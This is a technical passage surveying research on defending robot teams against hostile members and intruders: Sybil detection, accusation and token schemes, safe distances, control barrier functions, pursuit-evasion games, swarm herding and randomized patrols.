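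RoboRebound also can't detect false signals from outside. A drone that receives a fake GPS position and responds as its program requires will pass every audit, because the sensor chip records what the sensor measured, even if that measurement is wrong.

### When a robot can't safely stop

Cutting the power to a slow wheeled robot is usually harmless. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power while flying 20 metres up at 8 metres per second would fall for about two seconds, land some 16 metres further on and hit the ground at about 21 metres per second. A ground robot that stops in a doorway or an emergency route can block people, so switching it off there may help an attacker who only wants to cause a blockage.

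Gandhi and colleagues also allow safe mode to run a simple backup controller instead of cutting the power. The backup could land a drone or drive a robot to the side of an aisle. But a backup that lands a drone needs working sensors, a way to choose a clear spot, and protection from the hijacked main computer. It would be much harder to check than two short programs, and a flaw in it would give the attacker a new target.

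### One robot posing as many

Voting and auditing both rely on counting robots, so an attacker that can fake extra robots can defeat them. In a Sybil attack, one machine sends messages under many false identities. Suppose the hostile robot in the averaging example sends 100 under two names. With F = 1, the robot at 5 discards only one of the 100s and moves to (5 + 5 + 6 + 100) / 4 = 29.

A central authority can prevent robots from using false identities by giving each one a secret key, as RoboRebound's owner does before a mission. Keys are harder to manage when robots from different owners come and go. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) instead describes a way to check where radio signals come from. A signal reaches the receiver both directly and by bouncing off walls and furniture, so it arrives from several directions with different strengths,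 in a pattern that depends on where the transmitter is. A robot can put any name in a message, but if it uses one antenna, all its false identities produce the same pattern.

Measuring a signal's direction normally takes an array of antennas that is too bulky for a small drone. In this method, a drone with two ordinary antennas spins in place as it listens and combines the measurements from many angles as if they came from a large array. It also uses the ratio between the signals at its two antennas, so an attacker can't disguise itself by changing its transmission power.

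The drone then gives each identity i a confidence score:

αᵢ = βᵢ × Π (1 − γᵢⱼ), multiplied over all other identities j.

Here βᵢ is high if the signal comes from the direction of the position that i reported, and γᵢⱼ is high if i and j have matching patterns. An identity with β = 0.9 and similarities of 0.1 to two others scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. If one of those similarities is 0.95 instead, the score falls to 0.04. Gil and colleagues treated identities below 0.5 as fake.

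They tested this in a room with up to ten ground robots, one of which could invent further identities. The comparison method looked only at signal strength:

| Attacker | Fakes detected | Honest robots misjudged | Fakes detected by signal strength | Honest robots misjudged by signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
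| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In another test, a drone had to visit two honest customers while an attacker reported six false locations. Over ten layouts, the drone would have flown an average of 41.8 metres to visit every reported location, and 10.9 metres to visit only the honest customers. It flew 20.9 metres with the comparison method and 12.1 metres with the directional patterns.

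The method has trouble telling two robots apart when they are in the same direction and nothing reflects the signals. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, an honest robot in line with the attacker looked like another fake. An angle of 3 degrees between them was enough for the method to tell them apart. Indoors, reflections allowed it to do so even when they were in line.

A mobile attacker could exploit this in open air by lining itself up with an honest robot. At a distance of 12 metres, it would have to stay within about 60 centimetres of the line between that robot and the drone. The honest robot would lose its influence, although the attacker's own identities would score badly too.

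Gil and colleagues also assume that each attacker has one antenna and that the drones doing the checking are honest. Later work tried to simplify the equipment and cover more attackers. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) needs only one antenna, because the robot carries small tags that create extra reflections on command. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) deals with attackers that work together.

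### Accusing a teammate

Once robots have reliable identities, they can report each other. In the scheme by Wardega and colleagues, a robot might catch a teammate misbehaving, for example, by traveling to a target the teammate reported and finding nothing there. It then broadcasts a signed accusation, and the other robots pass it on.

Hostile robots can accuse honest ones, but the scheme assumes that honest robots accuse only hostile ones, so at least one of the two robots in every accusation is hostile. Each robot looks for the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, then blocks both the accuser and the accused in each one, without trying to decide which is right.

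In one example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 are hostile and report false targets. Robot 0 accuses robot 1, robot 5 accuses robot 6, and robot 3, which can see the real target, accuses both. The calculation picks the pairs 0–1 and 3–6, so the team blocks both hostile robots and two honest ones, robots 0 and 3. The blocked honest robots still move to the target and forward messages, but the team ignores their observations and so loses robot 3's sighting of the real target.

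Each blocked pair contains at least one hostile robot, so F hostile robots can get at most F honest ones blocked. With 3 hostile robots in a team of 20, at least 14 robots stay unblocked, however many false accusations the hostile robots make. The team is certain to block all the hostile robots only if, for any group of them, the number of different honest robots that have accused its members is at least the size of the group.

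This scheme can work with fewer links between robots than W-MSR, and one honest observer is enough to spread accurate information. It also doesn't require knowing the number of hostile robots in advance. Wardega and colleagues simulated it with hundreds of robots on tasks such as tracking a target and synchronising clocks.

Its weak point is the assumption that honest robots never make a false accusation. If a moving target leaves before a teammate arrives, a poorly designed rule could lead one honest robot to accuse another. An outside attacker could cause this by showing itself to one robot and driving away before the next arrives. Designers can require stronger evidence before an accusation, but this gives hostile robots more time to act.

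### Making robots pay for their reports

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) used digital tokens instead of accusations. Their robots had to estimate what share of a floor's tiles were white (the true figure was 25%). Each robot drove around at random, formed its own estimate and paid 40 tokens to submit it.

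A shared program collects one estimate for each robot in the swarm, rejects those that differ from the swarm's current estimate by more than 20 percentage points, and averages the rest. It returns 40 tokens to each robot whose estimate it accepted and divides the rejected robots' tokens among them. If it rejects 3 of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots each gain about 9 tokens.

Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens, but the time between payments keeps doubling. At the fastest possible rate, a robot whose estimates never passed could afford four estimates in the first hour and only two more in the next nine hours.

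The robots run this economy without a central computer by keeping the accounts on a blockchain, a record that each of them stores and that changes only when a majority agrees. The real robots exchanged this data only within 10 centimetres of each other, so an attacker had to get close to take part.

In tests with 24 real robots, the swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points when up to 9 of the robots always reported 0% white tiles. With 9 such robots, a plain average would be about 15.6%, an error of more than 9 points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them hostile, the median error stayed below 3 points.

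The tests used a simple kind of lie. A robot that keeps its false reports within 20 points of the swarm's estimate gets paid for them, and can slowly push the estimate in one direction. Strobel and colleagues expect the honest majority to limit this drift. They also suggest, but did not test, having robots commit to an encoded estimate before seeing the others' estimates.

Honest robots can also be penalized. In one run, two of them submitted poor estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and they earned far less than the others for the rest of the run. This matters little when the robots are counting tiles, but a rescue team could lose the reports of a robot whose first estimates were poor.

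The blockchain software raised the average processor load on the small robots from about 5% to 31%. New records were at least 15 seconds apart. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 15 metres in that time, so the system can help a swarm agree on a map but is too slow to prevent a collision. In 2024, the same laboratory in Brussels applied blockchains to shared mapping and to robots that train a neural network together. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* uses similar payments to let robots with different owners buy and sell directions.

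### When half the team has the same flaw

All these defences assume that most robots are honest, which is reasonable if an attacker has to capture them one at a time. That is less reasonable if they all run the same software, because malware that can infect one can infect the rest. The number F then jumps from one or two to half the team or more.

Each defence fails in a different way. W-MSR fails when there are more false values than its filter removes. Under the accusation scheme, 10 hostile robots in a team of 20 could get all 10 honest ones blocked. Strobel and colleagues state that the blockchain can no longer be trusted once an attacker controls more than half the robots, and that an attacker might gain a majority in a smaller group that has lost contact with the rest. An outside attack drone that splits a swarm could help create such a group.

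RoboRebound can fail well before half the team is hostile if its designer chose a low limit, f. With f = 3, each robot needs four tokens to keep running. Five hijacked robots within range of each other could supply each other with enough tokens, even though their chips still work correctly.

Mixing different kinds of robots would help. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) analyses networks made up of different types of members. A defence can then require support from several types instead of from many individuals. If a flaw affects only one type, an attacker who infects every robot of that type still controls the support of only one type. The same rule limits false identities, because copies of one robot all count as the same type. However, the owner has to buy, update and repair several kinds of robot, and they may still share a flawed radio chip or software library.

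### What exclusion can't do

A robot can still park in an aisle or drive at its former teammates after they block its messages or take its tokens, so they still have to avoid it. Wardega and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal in which honest patrol robots surround a misbehaving member and obstruct it, but this takes several robots away from their work. RoboRebound stops the robot, but only if the robot's owner installed the chips in advance.

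Excluding a member does not stop an outside attacker. An outside robot has no vote to discount, no tokens to lose and no trusted chip that could stop its motors. If it does not transmit, it also has no radio signature to detect, but it can still push, block or mislead the team by moving.

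## Keeping a safe distance from a hostile robot

A robot that meets a hostile machine has to decide how much room to give it. If the robot always yields, the attacker can control where it goes, as the attack drones did when they drove swarm members into walls and each other, but if it doesn't yield, the attacker may hit it. An attacker may also accept losing a small, cheap drone to damage an expensive delivery robot, so the drone may be less likely to swerve.

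Most collision-avoidance methods assume that the other robot will also try to avoid a crash. Worst-case methods drop this assumption, but they also make a robot more cautious around people and machines that aren't hostile.

### When the other robot doesn't do its half

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) is a standard method for robots that share a space. When two robots are on course to collide, each finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would keep them apart for the next few seconds. It makes half of this change and relies on the other robot to make the other half. If both made the whole change, each would find the way clear, turn back toward its goal and have to swerve again.

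Suppose two robots are 10 metres apart and drive straight at each other at 1 metre per second each. Their centres have to stay at least 1 metre apart. The smallest change that achieves this is

relative speed × required separation / distance = 2 × 1 / 10 = 0.2 metres per second,

so each robot adds 0.1 metres per second sideways.

If the other robot makes no change, the first one is still 0.1 metres per second short. Each time it recalculates, it makes half of the remaining change, so its sideways speed rises from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and approaches 0.2. A robot that recalculates several times a second can therefore avoid an unresponsive neighbour by making nearly all of the change itself.

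An attacker that steers toward its victim is harder to avoid. If the victim adds 0.1 metres per second to one side and the attacker does the same, their relative velocity doesn't change and they remain on a collision course. The velocity change needed to avoid a collision also grows as they get closer, from 0.4 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres to 1 metre per second at 2 metres.

ORCA guarantees safety only if every robot does its share to avoid collisions and a safe velocity exists. Yeke and colleagues, who attacked ORCA with false position reports, write that if no safe velocity exists, it picks the safest one it can find, which may still lead to a collision. If the robots stop instead, they can wait for each other indefinitely. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) add in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that real pedestrians don't always do their share.

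### Allowing for everything the attacker could do

A worst-case method considers everywhere the attacker could go, however unlikely. The positions it could occupy after a given time form its "reachable set". For a robot that can turn instantly and travel at 5 metres per second, the reachable set after 0.7 seconds is a circle with a radius of 3.5 metres. A car-like robot has a smaller set because it can't move sideways. The victim then chooses only actions that keep it safe wherever the attacker goes in this set.

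Suppose the victim is travelling at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs

2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.9 metres

to stop, which takes 0.2 + 2/4 = 0.7 seconds. An attacker that approaches head-on at 5 metres per second covers 3.5 metres in that time. The victim will therefore be at rest when they touch only if it starts to react when the attacker is at least 0.9 + 3.5 = 4.4 metres away. For an attacker at 1 metre per second, 1.6 metres is enough, and at 10 metres per second the distance is 7.9 metres.

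An attacker faster than its victim can still hit it after it stops, so the victim can only guarantee that it won't be moving when they collide. Robotics researchers call this weaker guarantee "passive safety". It is still useful, because a robot that has stopped can't run into a bystander, as it might while dodging the attacker.

Stopping also softens the impact, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed at which the two robots meet. In this example they would meet at 7 metres per second if the victim kept driving and at 5 if it stopped, which cuts the energy by about half. If the victim backed away at 2 metres per second, they would meet at 3, and the energy would be 82% lower than if it kept driving. But backing away lets the attacker herd the victim into a trap. Stopping prevents this, although the attacker can then hold the victim in place. Stopping may be the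 better choice for a sturdy ground robot. A hovering drone has less to gain from stopping, because even a light collision can bring it down.

### Limiting commands with a barrier function

A control barrier function lets a robot keep working near danger while it limits how fast the danger can grow. The designer chooses a measure of safety, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the unsafe region. The controller allows only commands for which

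rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If the planned command breaks this rule, the controller replaces it with the closest command that obeys it. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h does, so h can't fall below zero.

For example, let h be the gap between two robots minus 1 metre, with α = 0.5 per second. When the gap is 3 metres, h is 2 metres and the gap may shrink at up to 1 metre per second. When the gap is 1.2 metres, it may shrink at only 0.1 metres per second.

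Suppose an attacker approaches at 1.5 metres per second. With a gap of 3 metres, the victim has to back away at 0.5 metres per second. When the gap has shrunk to 1 metre, it has to retreat at the attacker's full speed. A victim that can travel at 2 metres per second can do this as long as it has space behind it. It stays safe, but the attacker still forces it to move. If the attacker approached at 5 metres per second, the victim would have to retreat at 4 metres per second from a gap of 3 metres, which is beyond its top speed.

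*Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2021) applies this idea to teams with hostile members. The honest robots assume that each hostile robot uses its full control effort to reduce h, and they choose commands that outweigh that effect. They also keep an extra margin because a robot's computer normally holds each command until its next update, while the attackers keep moving.

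Usevitch and Panagou tested the method in two simulations. In one, three honest ground robots tried to hold a formation while two hostile robots each chased the nearest honest one. In the other, four honest robots moved in three dimensions among ten obstacles while four hostile robots chased them. The honest robots stayed safe in both. When Usevitch and Panagou removed the extra margin from the ground-robot simulation, the robots briefly broke their safety limit.

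The attackers had a disadvantage in both simulations. Their top speed was half that of the honest robots in one and three-quarters in the other. The honest robots also knew from the start which robots were hostile.

Even slow attackers can win if they leave a robot with no safe command. They might surround it or pin it against an obstacle, as in two examples from Usevitch and Panagou. When their controller can't find a command that obeys the rule, the robot does what it can to limit the danger, but its safety isn't guaranteed. Usevitch and Panagou describe it as an open problem to determine which starting positions ensure that a robot with complex dynamics will always have a safe command.

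*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the theory to safety measures that are matrices instead of single numbers. Matrices can express more complicated conditions, such as requiring a robot to satisfy any three of five limits. The extra margin in this version is proportional to the time between updates, so a robot that updates its commands 10 times a second needs ten times the margin of one that updates 100 times a second. The proof still assumes that a safe command exists in every situation, and the paper contains no simulations or experiments.

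### Keeping a team connected as well as safe

A team that uses W-MSR to limit the influence of hostile members also has to stay well connected, which can conflict with keeping its distance from obstacles and other robots. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Resilience using Control Barrier Functions* (Cavorsi, Capelli and colleagues, 2022) uses barrier functions to handle all of these requirements together. Cavorsi, Capelli and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in 2023.

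Checking exactly whether a network is robust enough for W-MSR takes too long for large teams. The group instead used "algebraic connectivity", written λ₂, a number that rises as the robots gain more and stronger links. If λ₂ is above 4F, the team can tolerate F hostile members, so the barrier function is

h = λ₂ − 4F − ε,

where ε is a small safety margin. In this method λ₂ can't exceed the number of robots, so fewer than a quarter of them may be hostile. A team of eight can tolerate one hostile member, and tolerating two takes at least nine robots.

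Separate barrier functions keep the robots a minimum distance from obstacles and each other. To allow for delays, each robot reduces the measured gap by the distance two robots would close during the delay if they drove at each other at top speed. This calculation uses the team's own top speed, so it would underestimate the danger from a faster outsider.

The group ran 20 experiments with small wheeled robots in a 4-by-8-metre area. The robots had to agree on a heading and travel together while staying about 30 centimetres from obstacles and each other. One randomly chosen robot kept reporting a different heading. The robots stayed sufficiently connected and never collided. In a comparison run with a controller that only kept the network connected, two robots strayed too far from the others to agree on a heading.

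The hostile robot lied about its heading but moved with the team, because moving differently could have given it away. The experiments are therefore good evidence that barrier functions can protect a vote while robots move among obstacles, but they don't test whether the method stops a robot that tries to ram its teammates.

Strict connectivity also restricts where a team can go. For ten simulated robots with a radio range of 2 metres and up to two hostile members, Cavorsi and colleagues calculated that the team could safely split only around obstacles up to 54 centimetres wide. At a wider obstacle, the robots on one side have to turn back and join the others, and the team may get stuck. An outside attacker could exploit this by parking beside a narrow pillar, so that the two together are too wide for the team to split around.

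In a corridor that fits one robot at a time, the team can't keep the required connectivity. The researchers therefore designed a version that gives up some connectivity when necessary. A setting called the gain determines how strongly the robots favour progress over connectivity. In a simulation with eight robots, the team stalled in the corridor at gains below 1.3 and got through at higher ones. The researchers' formula gave 2.6 as a gain that would always be enough. While the robots are in the corridor, however, a hostile member may be able to prevent them from agreeing.

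### The price of caution

Extra caution can stop a robot from moving through a crowd, even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that ORCA kept robots safe in dense crowds but often made them freeze, so they trained a neural network to keep the robot moving. With up to 21 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre space, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, but only 86% were free of collisions.

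In *EvoPlan* (2026), a simulated robot crossed a factory containing up to 50 pedestrians. With ten pedestrians, it kept about 1 metre away from them and had no collisions. With more pedestrians, it passed closer to them to keep moving, and with 50 it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

The 4.4-metre rule from the stopping example would have prevented the robot from causing those collisions, but the robot would hardly have moved. A person can also run at 5 metres per second, so the robot would have to apply the rule to pedestrians as well as the attacker. At the highest density in *EvoPlan*, a circle with a radius of 4.4 metres would contain 2.5 people on average. If people were scattered at random, the circle would be empty about 8% of the time at that density, and about 60% of the time with ten pedestrians in the whole area.

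Slowing down is a useful compromise. At 0.5 metres per second, the same robot stops within 13 centimetres in about a third of a second, so it doesn't need to react until the attacker is 1.8 metres away. It can keep working with people much closer to it, but the trip takes four times as long.

Better predictions can also prevent unnecessary stops. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) compares a planner that predicts where pedestrians will go with one that uses only their current positions. The simpler planner succeeded in 78% of runs in sparse crowds but 18% in dense ones, mostly because of collisions. The predictive planner steered around people early and, in dense crowds, waited for the way to clear. Waiting works because pedestrians eventually walk on, but an attacker can stay where it is or move whenever a gap opens.

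*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* examines how barrier functions can bring robots to a standstill before they reach their goals, even though none of the robots is hostile. An attacker could try to cause such a standstill.

### Telling an attack from a fault

A hostile robot can look much like a clumsy one, so it is hard for a robot to save its most cautious behaviour for machines it suspects. A delivery robot with a faulty sensor may cut across another's path, and two robots that meet in a corridor may block each other by both moving to one side and then both moving to the other. The victim has to keep clear whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the victim decides whether to abandon its trip, call a guard or report the other robot.

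Repeated close approaches are better evidence of hostility than a single one. A robot with a jammed wheel will keep turning the same way regardless of what its neighbours do, while an attacker has to respond to its victim. The victim can test for this response by changing course at random and checking whether the other robot follows. But a harmless robot on the same route may make several of the same turns, and an attacker can hold back during the test.

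Mustafa and Panagou's *Adversary Detection and Resilient Control for Multi-Agent Systems* presents a detector that measures how robots behave in relation to a "critical region" for the team's operation. Usevitch and Panagou's method requires knowing the attackers in advance, and combining detection with control in this way could remove that requirement.

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters, it will raise 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The 1% false-alarm rate in this example is close to that of reliable detectors on drones, which Yeke and colleagues say is usually below 1%.

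### Fleeing and hiding

A robot can also escalate its response in stages as the risk grows. In *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) borrowed this approach from prey animals. They simulated a delivery rover chased by a drone. The rover calculated a risk score from the drone's distance, sound and speed and from its own battery level. As the score rose, the rover first drove faster toward its destination, then zigzagged, and finally headed for a shelter.

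The researchers also considered having a robot play dead by shutting down, or drop its parcel as a distraction, much as some lizards shed their tails. They did not test either response.

They ran 900 simulations, using the same 150 starting layouts for each combination of drone and response. A "persistent" drone chased the rover until the end, while a "cautious" one gave up in time to return to its base:

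| Drone | Rover's responses | Reached destination | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | None | 138 of 150 | 11 |
| Persistent | Fleeing only | 138 of 150 | 12 |
| Persistent | Fleeing, zigzagging and hiding | 116 of 150 | 32 |
| Cautious | None | 145 of 150 | 5 |
| Cautious | Fleeing only | 145 of 150 | 2 |
| Cautious | Fleeing, zigzagging and hiding | 143 of 150 | 6 |

The rover reached its destination no more often when it fled than when it ignored the drone, and using the full set of responses nearly tripled captures by the persistent drone. In some runs, the shelter was in the drone's direction, so the rover drove toward the drone. In others, the rover switched back and forth between heading for the shelter and heading for its destination as the risk score rose and fell, while the drone caught up.

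Chiu and colleagues also counted a greater distance from the drone as a success. Fleeing did better by that measure, increasing the distance from the persistent drone in 114 of the 138 runs in which the rover escaped. But a rover with a parcel to deliver gains little from the extra distance if it is no more likely to arrive. The test also favored the rover, which could flee at twice the drone's speed.

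The risk score was poor evidence of hostility as well. The simulation calculated the drone's sound and speed from its distance, so three of the four factors measured much the same thing. The score would also have risen for a harmless drone flying the same way. The study is an early demonstration of graded responses, and its results give good reason to compare each response with doing nothing.

### What a false alarm costs people nearby

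A robot that flees from a harmless neighbour may put people at risk. Suppose the robot in the stopping example doubles its speed from 2 to 4 metres per second. Its stopping distance rises from 0.9 to 2.8 metres, and it hits anyone in its way with four times the energy. Zigzagging adds to the danger because people can't predict where the robot will go.

Stopping is usually safer, but a person walking close behind may trip over the robot, and it could block a bed in a hospital corridor. If the robot calls security, a guard may confront someone who only walked past it.

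An attacker can also trigger these reactions on purpose. If a robot always flees from a fast approach, a hostile drone can drive it into a crowd without itself touching anyone. Designers can limit this risk by choosing a first response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as slowing down, moving to the side and asking an operator to look through the camera. Even when the threat is real, the robot should speed up only if it can still stop within the space it can see is clear.

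## Pursuit, interception and patrol

A robot that flees or keeps its distance leaves the attacker free to try again. To end the threat, a defender has to catch the attacker, block it, or at least notice it in time to call for help. Mathematicians study chases as pursuit games, in which each side chooses its movements knowing that the other will react. Rufus Isaacs set out the theory in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. In the version most relevant here, an attacker tries to reach a site and a defender tries to catch it first.

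### The points an attacker can reach first

Suppose the attacker is at (0, 0) and the defender is at (−d, 0). The attacker's top speed is m times the defender's, with m below 1. If both run straight to a point (x, y), they arrive together when the attacker's distance is m times the defender's:

√(x² + y²) = m √((x + d)² + y²).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

(1 − m²)(x² + y²) − 2m²dx = m²d².

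Dividing by 1 − m² and completing the square gives

(x − m²d/(1 − m²))² + y² = (md/(1 − m²))².

This is a circle, called the Apollonius circle, with radius md/(1 − m²). Its centre lies m²d/(1 − m²) from the attacker, on the side away from the defender. The attacker can reach every point inside the circle before the defender can.

If d is 100 metres, the attacker moves at 6 metres per second and the defender at 10, then m is 0.6. The radius is 60/0.64 = 93.75 metres, and the centre is 36/0.64 = 56.25 metres from the attacker, on the side away from the defender. The circle extends 150 metres from the attacker in that direction but only 37.5 metres toward the defender. A direct chase also gives the 150 metres, because the defender gains 4 metres per second and closes the gap in 25 seconds, while the attacker travels at 6 metres per second.

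If any part of the site lies inside the Apollonius circle, the attacker can run straight there and win. If the circle misses the site, the defender can win, but this is harder to prove because the attacker may change direction at any time. *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Dorothy, Maity and colleagues, 2021) proves it by giving the defender a rule that always catches the attacker inside the original circle or within an arbitrarily small margin of it.

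The defender's starting position matters a great deal. In the example, the nearest point of the circle is 62.5 metres from the defender, so a defender that waits at the centre of a site can protect everything within that distance. If the attacker's speed rises from 6 to 9 metres per second, the protected distance falls only to about 53 metres. But if the attacker starts between the defender and the site, the same increase in speed raises the distance it can travel before being caught from 150 to 900 metres.

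Dorothy and colleagues show that a defender whose only aim is to protect a site doesn't need to know the attacker's speed. It can calculate the speed at which the circle would just touch the site and assume that the attacker is very slightly slower than that. Any slower attacker then loses, and a faster one would have won whatever the defender assumed.

### Why chasing is not enough

The most obvious rule is to always head for the attacker's current position, but this takes the defender along a curved path that is longer than necessary. Suppose the attacker in the example runs at right angles to the initial line between the two robots. A defender that knew this course could intercept the attacker after it had run 75 metres. A defender that chased it would catch it after 93.75 metres, 25% farther, and the attacker could reach a site outside the circle before then.

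The rule that Dorothy and colleagues propose corrects for this. At each moment the defender moves at full speed in the direction of

(R₀ − R) × (direction to the attacker) + m × (shift of the circle's centre).

Here R is the radius of the circle drawn from the current positions, R₀ is the original radius plus a small margin, and the shift is how far the centre has moved since the start. The first part closes the gap. The second turns the defender toward the side the circle is drifting to, so the attacker can't move the circle onto the site. The defender needs to know the attacker's current position but not its planned path.

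A defender that guards two sites can also lose by switching back and forth between them. If it always heads for whichever site is in more danger, an attacker can run straight ahead between the sites and keep both in equal danger, which makes the defender keep switching. If the attacker has more than about 79% of the defender's speed, the gap between attacker and defender grows until the attacker can turn and reach one of the sites. The proposed rule avoids this because it changes the defender's direction smoothly.

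All of this assumes that robots turn instantly, have no momentum and move in open space, and that a defender must reach the attacker's exact position to capture it. A real drone needs room to turn, which makes the circle inaccurate at short range, while a net makes capture easier. Walls also change the result because an attacker can put one between itself and the defender. *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles* (2024) uses a slightly enlarged circle to identify cases where the defenders can catch the attacker before it benefits from any obstacle.

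### Several attackers and defenders

When several defenders chase one attacker, each has its own circle. If they all follow the rule by Dorothy and colleagues, they confine the attacker to the area where the circles overlap. They can therefore protect a site that each would lose alone, and they don't have to communicate.

A team facing several attackers must decide which defender chases which attacker. Suppose defender A can stop attacker 1 or 2, defender B can stop only attacker 1, and defender C can stop only attacker 3. If A takes attacker 1 because it is closer, B can't stop either of the others and attacker 2 gets through. If A takes attacker 2 instead, the team stops all three. Finding the assignment that stops the most attackers is a maximum matching problem. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) applies maximum matching to defenders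 whose information about the attackers is out of date. After a delay of half a second, an attacker moving at 6 metres per second may be 3 metres from its last reported position.

That paper assumes that each defender can make only one capture. This suits a drone that destroys itself along with its target, but a robot that blocks or nets attackers could go on to the next. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025) studies a lone defender against several attackers and builds on the same pursuit rule. A lone defender is easy to distract. In the earlier example, an attacker that ran directly away would keep it busy for 25 seconds, long enough for a second attacker to cover 150 metres toward the site. The owner would lose the first attacker, but may not mind if it was a cheap robot sent as bait.

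### Herding a hostile swarm

Shooting down or ramming attackers over a city endangers the people below. Chipade and Panagou (2019), in *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in an Obstacle Environment*, propose surrounding a hostile swarm and leading it away instead. Their defenders form a "StringNet", a ring of robots joined by strings or other barriers that the attackers can't pass. The defenders proceed in three steps:

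1. They gather in an open semicircle across the attackers' shortest route to the protected area.
2. When the attackers arrive, the defenders spread out around them and close the ring.
3. They move the ring to a safe area, steering around buildings. They accelerate more gently than the attackers can, so that the attackers have time to move with them.

The number of defenders needed depends on how tightly the attackers fly together and how much room there is for the ring around them. The defenders are the corners of the ring, and its straight sides pass closer to the attackers than the corners do, so a ring with fewer defenders has to be larger. Suppose the attackers stay within 8 metres of their centre, the defenders can miss their assigned positions by 1 metre, and the streets leave room for a ring with a radius of 12 metres. Chipade and Panagou's formula then gives six defenders. With room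 for a 16-metre radius, four are enough.

Chipade and Panagou prove that the defenders will close the ring from almost any starting positions if their control settings are strong enough for the attackers' acceleration. But the ring traps the swarm only if the semicircle is ready before the attackers get too close to the protected area. The paper's only test is a simulation in which five defenders led four attackers to the safe area.

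The StringNet relies on the other side's collision avoidance, as does an attack drone that pushes a swarm around. The defenders don't need to know the details of the attackers' control rules. But an attacker that accepts a collision could fly into a string or a defender on purpose, and the simulation doesn't show what would happen then.

Flying attackers could also pass over or under a flat ring. Zhang, Chipade and Panagou (2020), in *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in Three-dimensional Spaces*, replace the ring with a closed shape made of triangular nets. From the defenders' starting positions, they calculate which attacker starting positions guarantee the defenders enough time to assemble. They again tested the method only in simulation. An enemy swarm could also split up, and *Multi-Swarm Herding* (2020) divides the defenders into groups that each enclose one part. The defence then needs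 many robots, enough for every group, while the attackers can split up with little effort.

### Patrolling against an intruder that watches

Patrol robots can detect intruders over a larger area than fixed cameras, but an intruder that watches them first can learn when each place will be empty. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2014) gives the example of four robots moving around a 100-metre fence at 1 metre per second. Evenly spaced, they visit every point once every 25 seconds, the best possible rate. An intruder that needs 20 seconds to get through the fence can start just after a robot passes, and the patrol will never catch it.

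The solution is to make the robots less predictable. For example, one robot might patrol a ring of eight segments, moving one segment per step, while an intruder has to stay in one segment for four steps. If the robot always goes clockwise, it visits the next four segments in that time, so it has no chance of detecting an intruder in the three segments behind it.

Now suppose that the robot chooses at random at every step whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise. The segment opposite is four steps away in either direction, so the robot reaches it in time only if it makes the same choice four times in a row:

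(1/2)⁴ + (1/2)⁴ = 1/8.

A patrol robot reaches a segment three steps away only if its first three choices are all right, which has a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8. The probability rises to 3/8 for a segment two steps away and 5/8 for a segment one step away. The intruder therefore faces at least a 1/8 chance of detection, however well it knows the patrol's method.

This is better than zero, but the intruder still gets through seven times out of eight. A second robot would help far more than randomness. If two robots start on opposite sides of the ring and both go clockwise, together they visit every segment within any four steps, so they detect every intruder.

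More generally, a fixed patrol catches every intruder that needs at least as long to get in as the time between visits. If an intruder needs less than about half that time, some segment is always too far from every robot to be reached soon enough. Random turns help only between these limits. The intruder at the 100-metre fence falls between them, because it needs 20 seconds, which is less than the 25 seconds between visits but more than half of that time.

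Agmon and colleagues also give a method for calculating the best probabilities, which are not always equal. With 16 segments between robots and an intrusion that takes 12 steps, a robot that can reverse freely should go one way about 71% of the time and the other way 29%. With equal odds, it would be near its starting point too often and neglect the segments halfway to the next robot. In the paper's main model, turning round takes a robot one step, which lowers the chance of detection.

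The robots should also stay evenly spaced and all turn at the same moment. If each turned independently, two neighbours could move apart and leave a wider gap. Turning together requires reliable communication, which an attacker with a mobile jammer might be able to interrupt. Poor sensors also lower the minimum chance of detection. If the robot on the eight-segment ring notices only 80% of the intruders it passes, that minimum falls from 12.5% to 10%.

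### An intruder that learns in an hour

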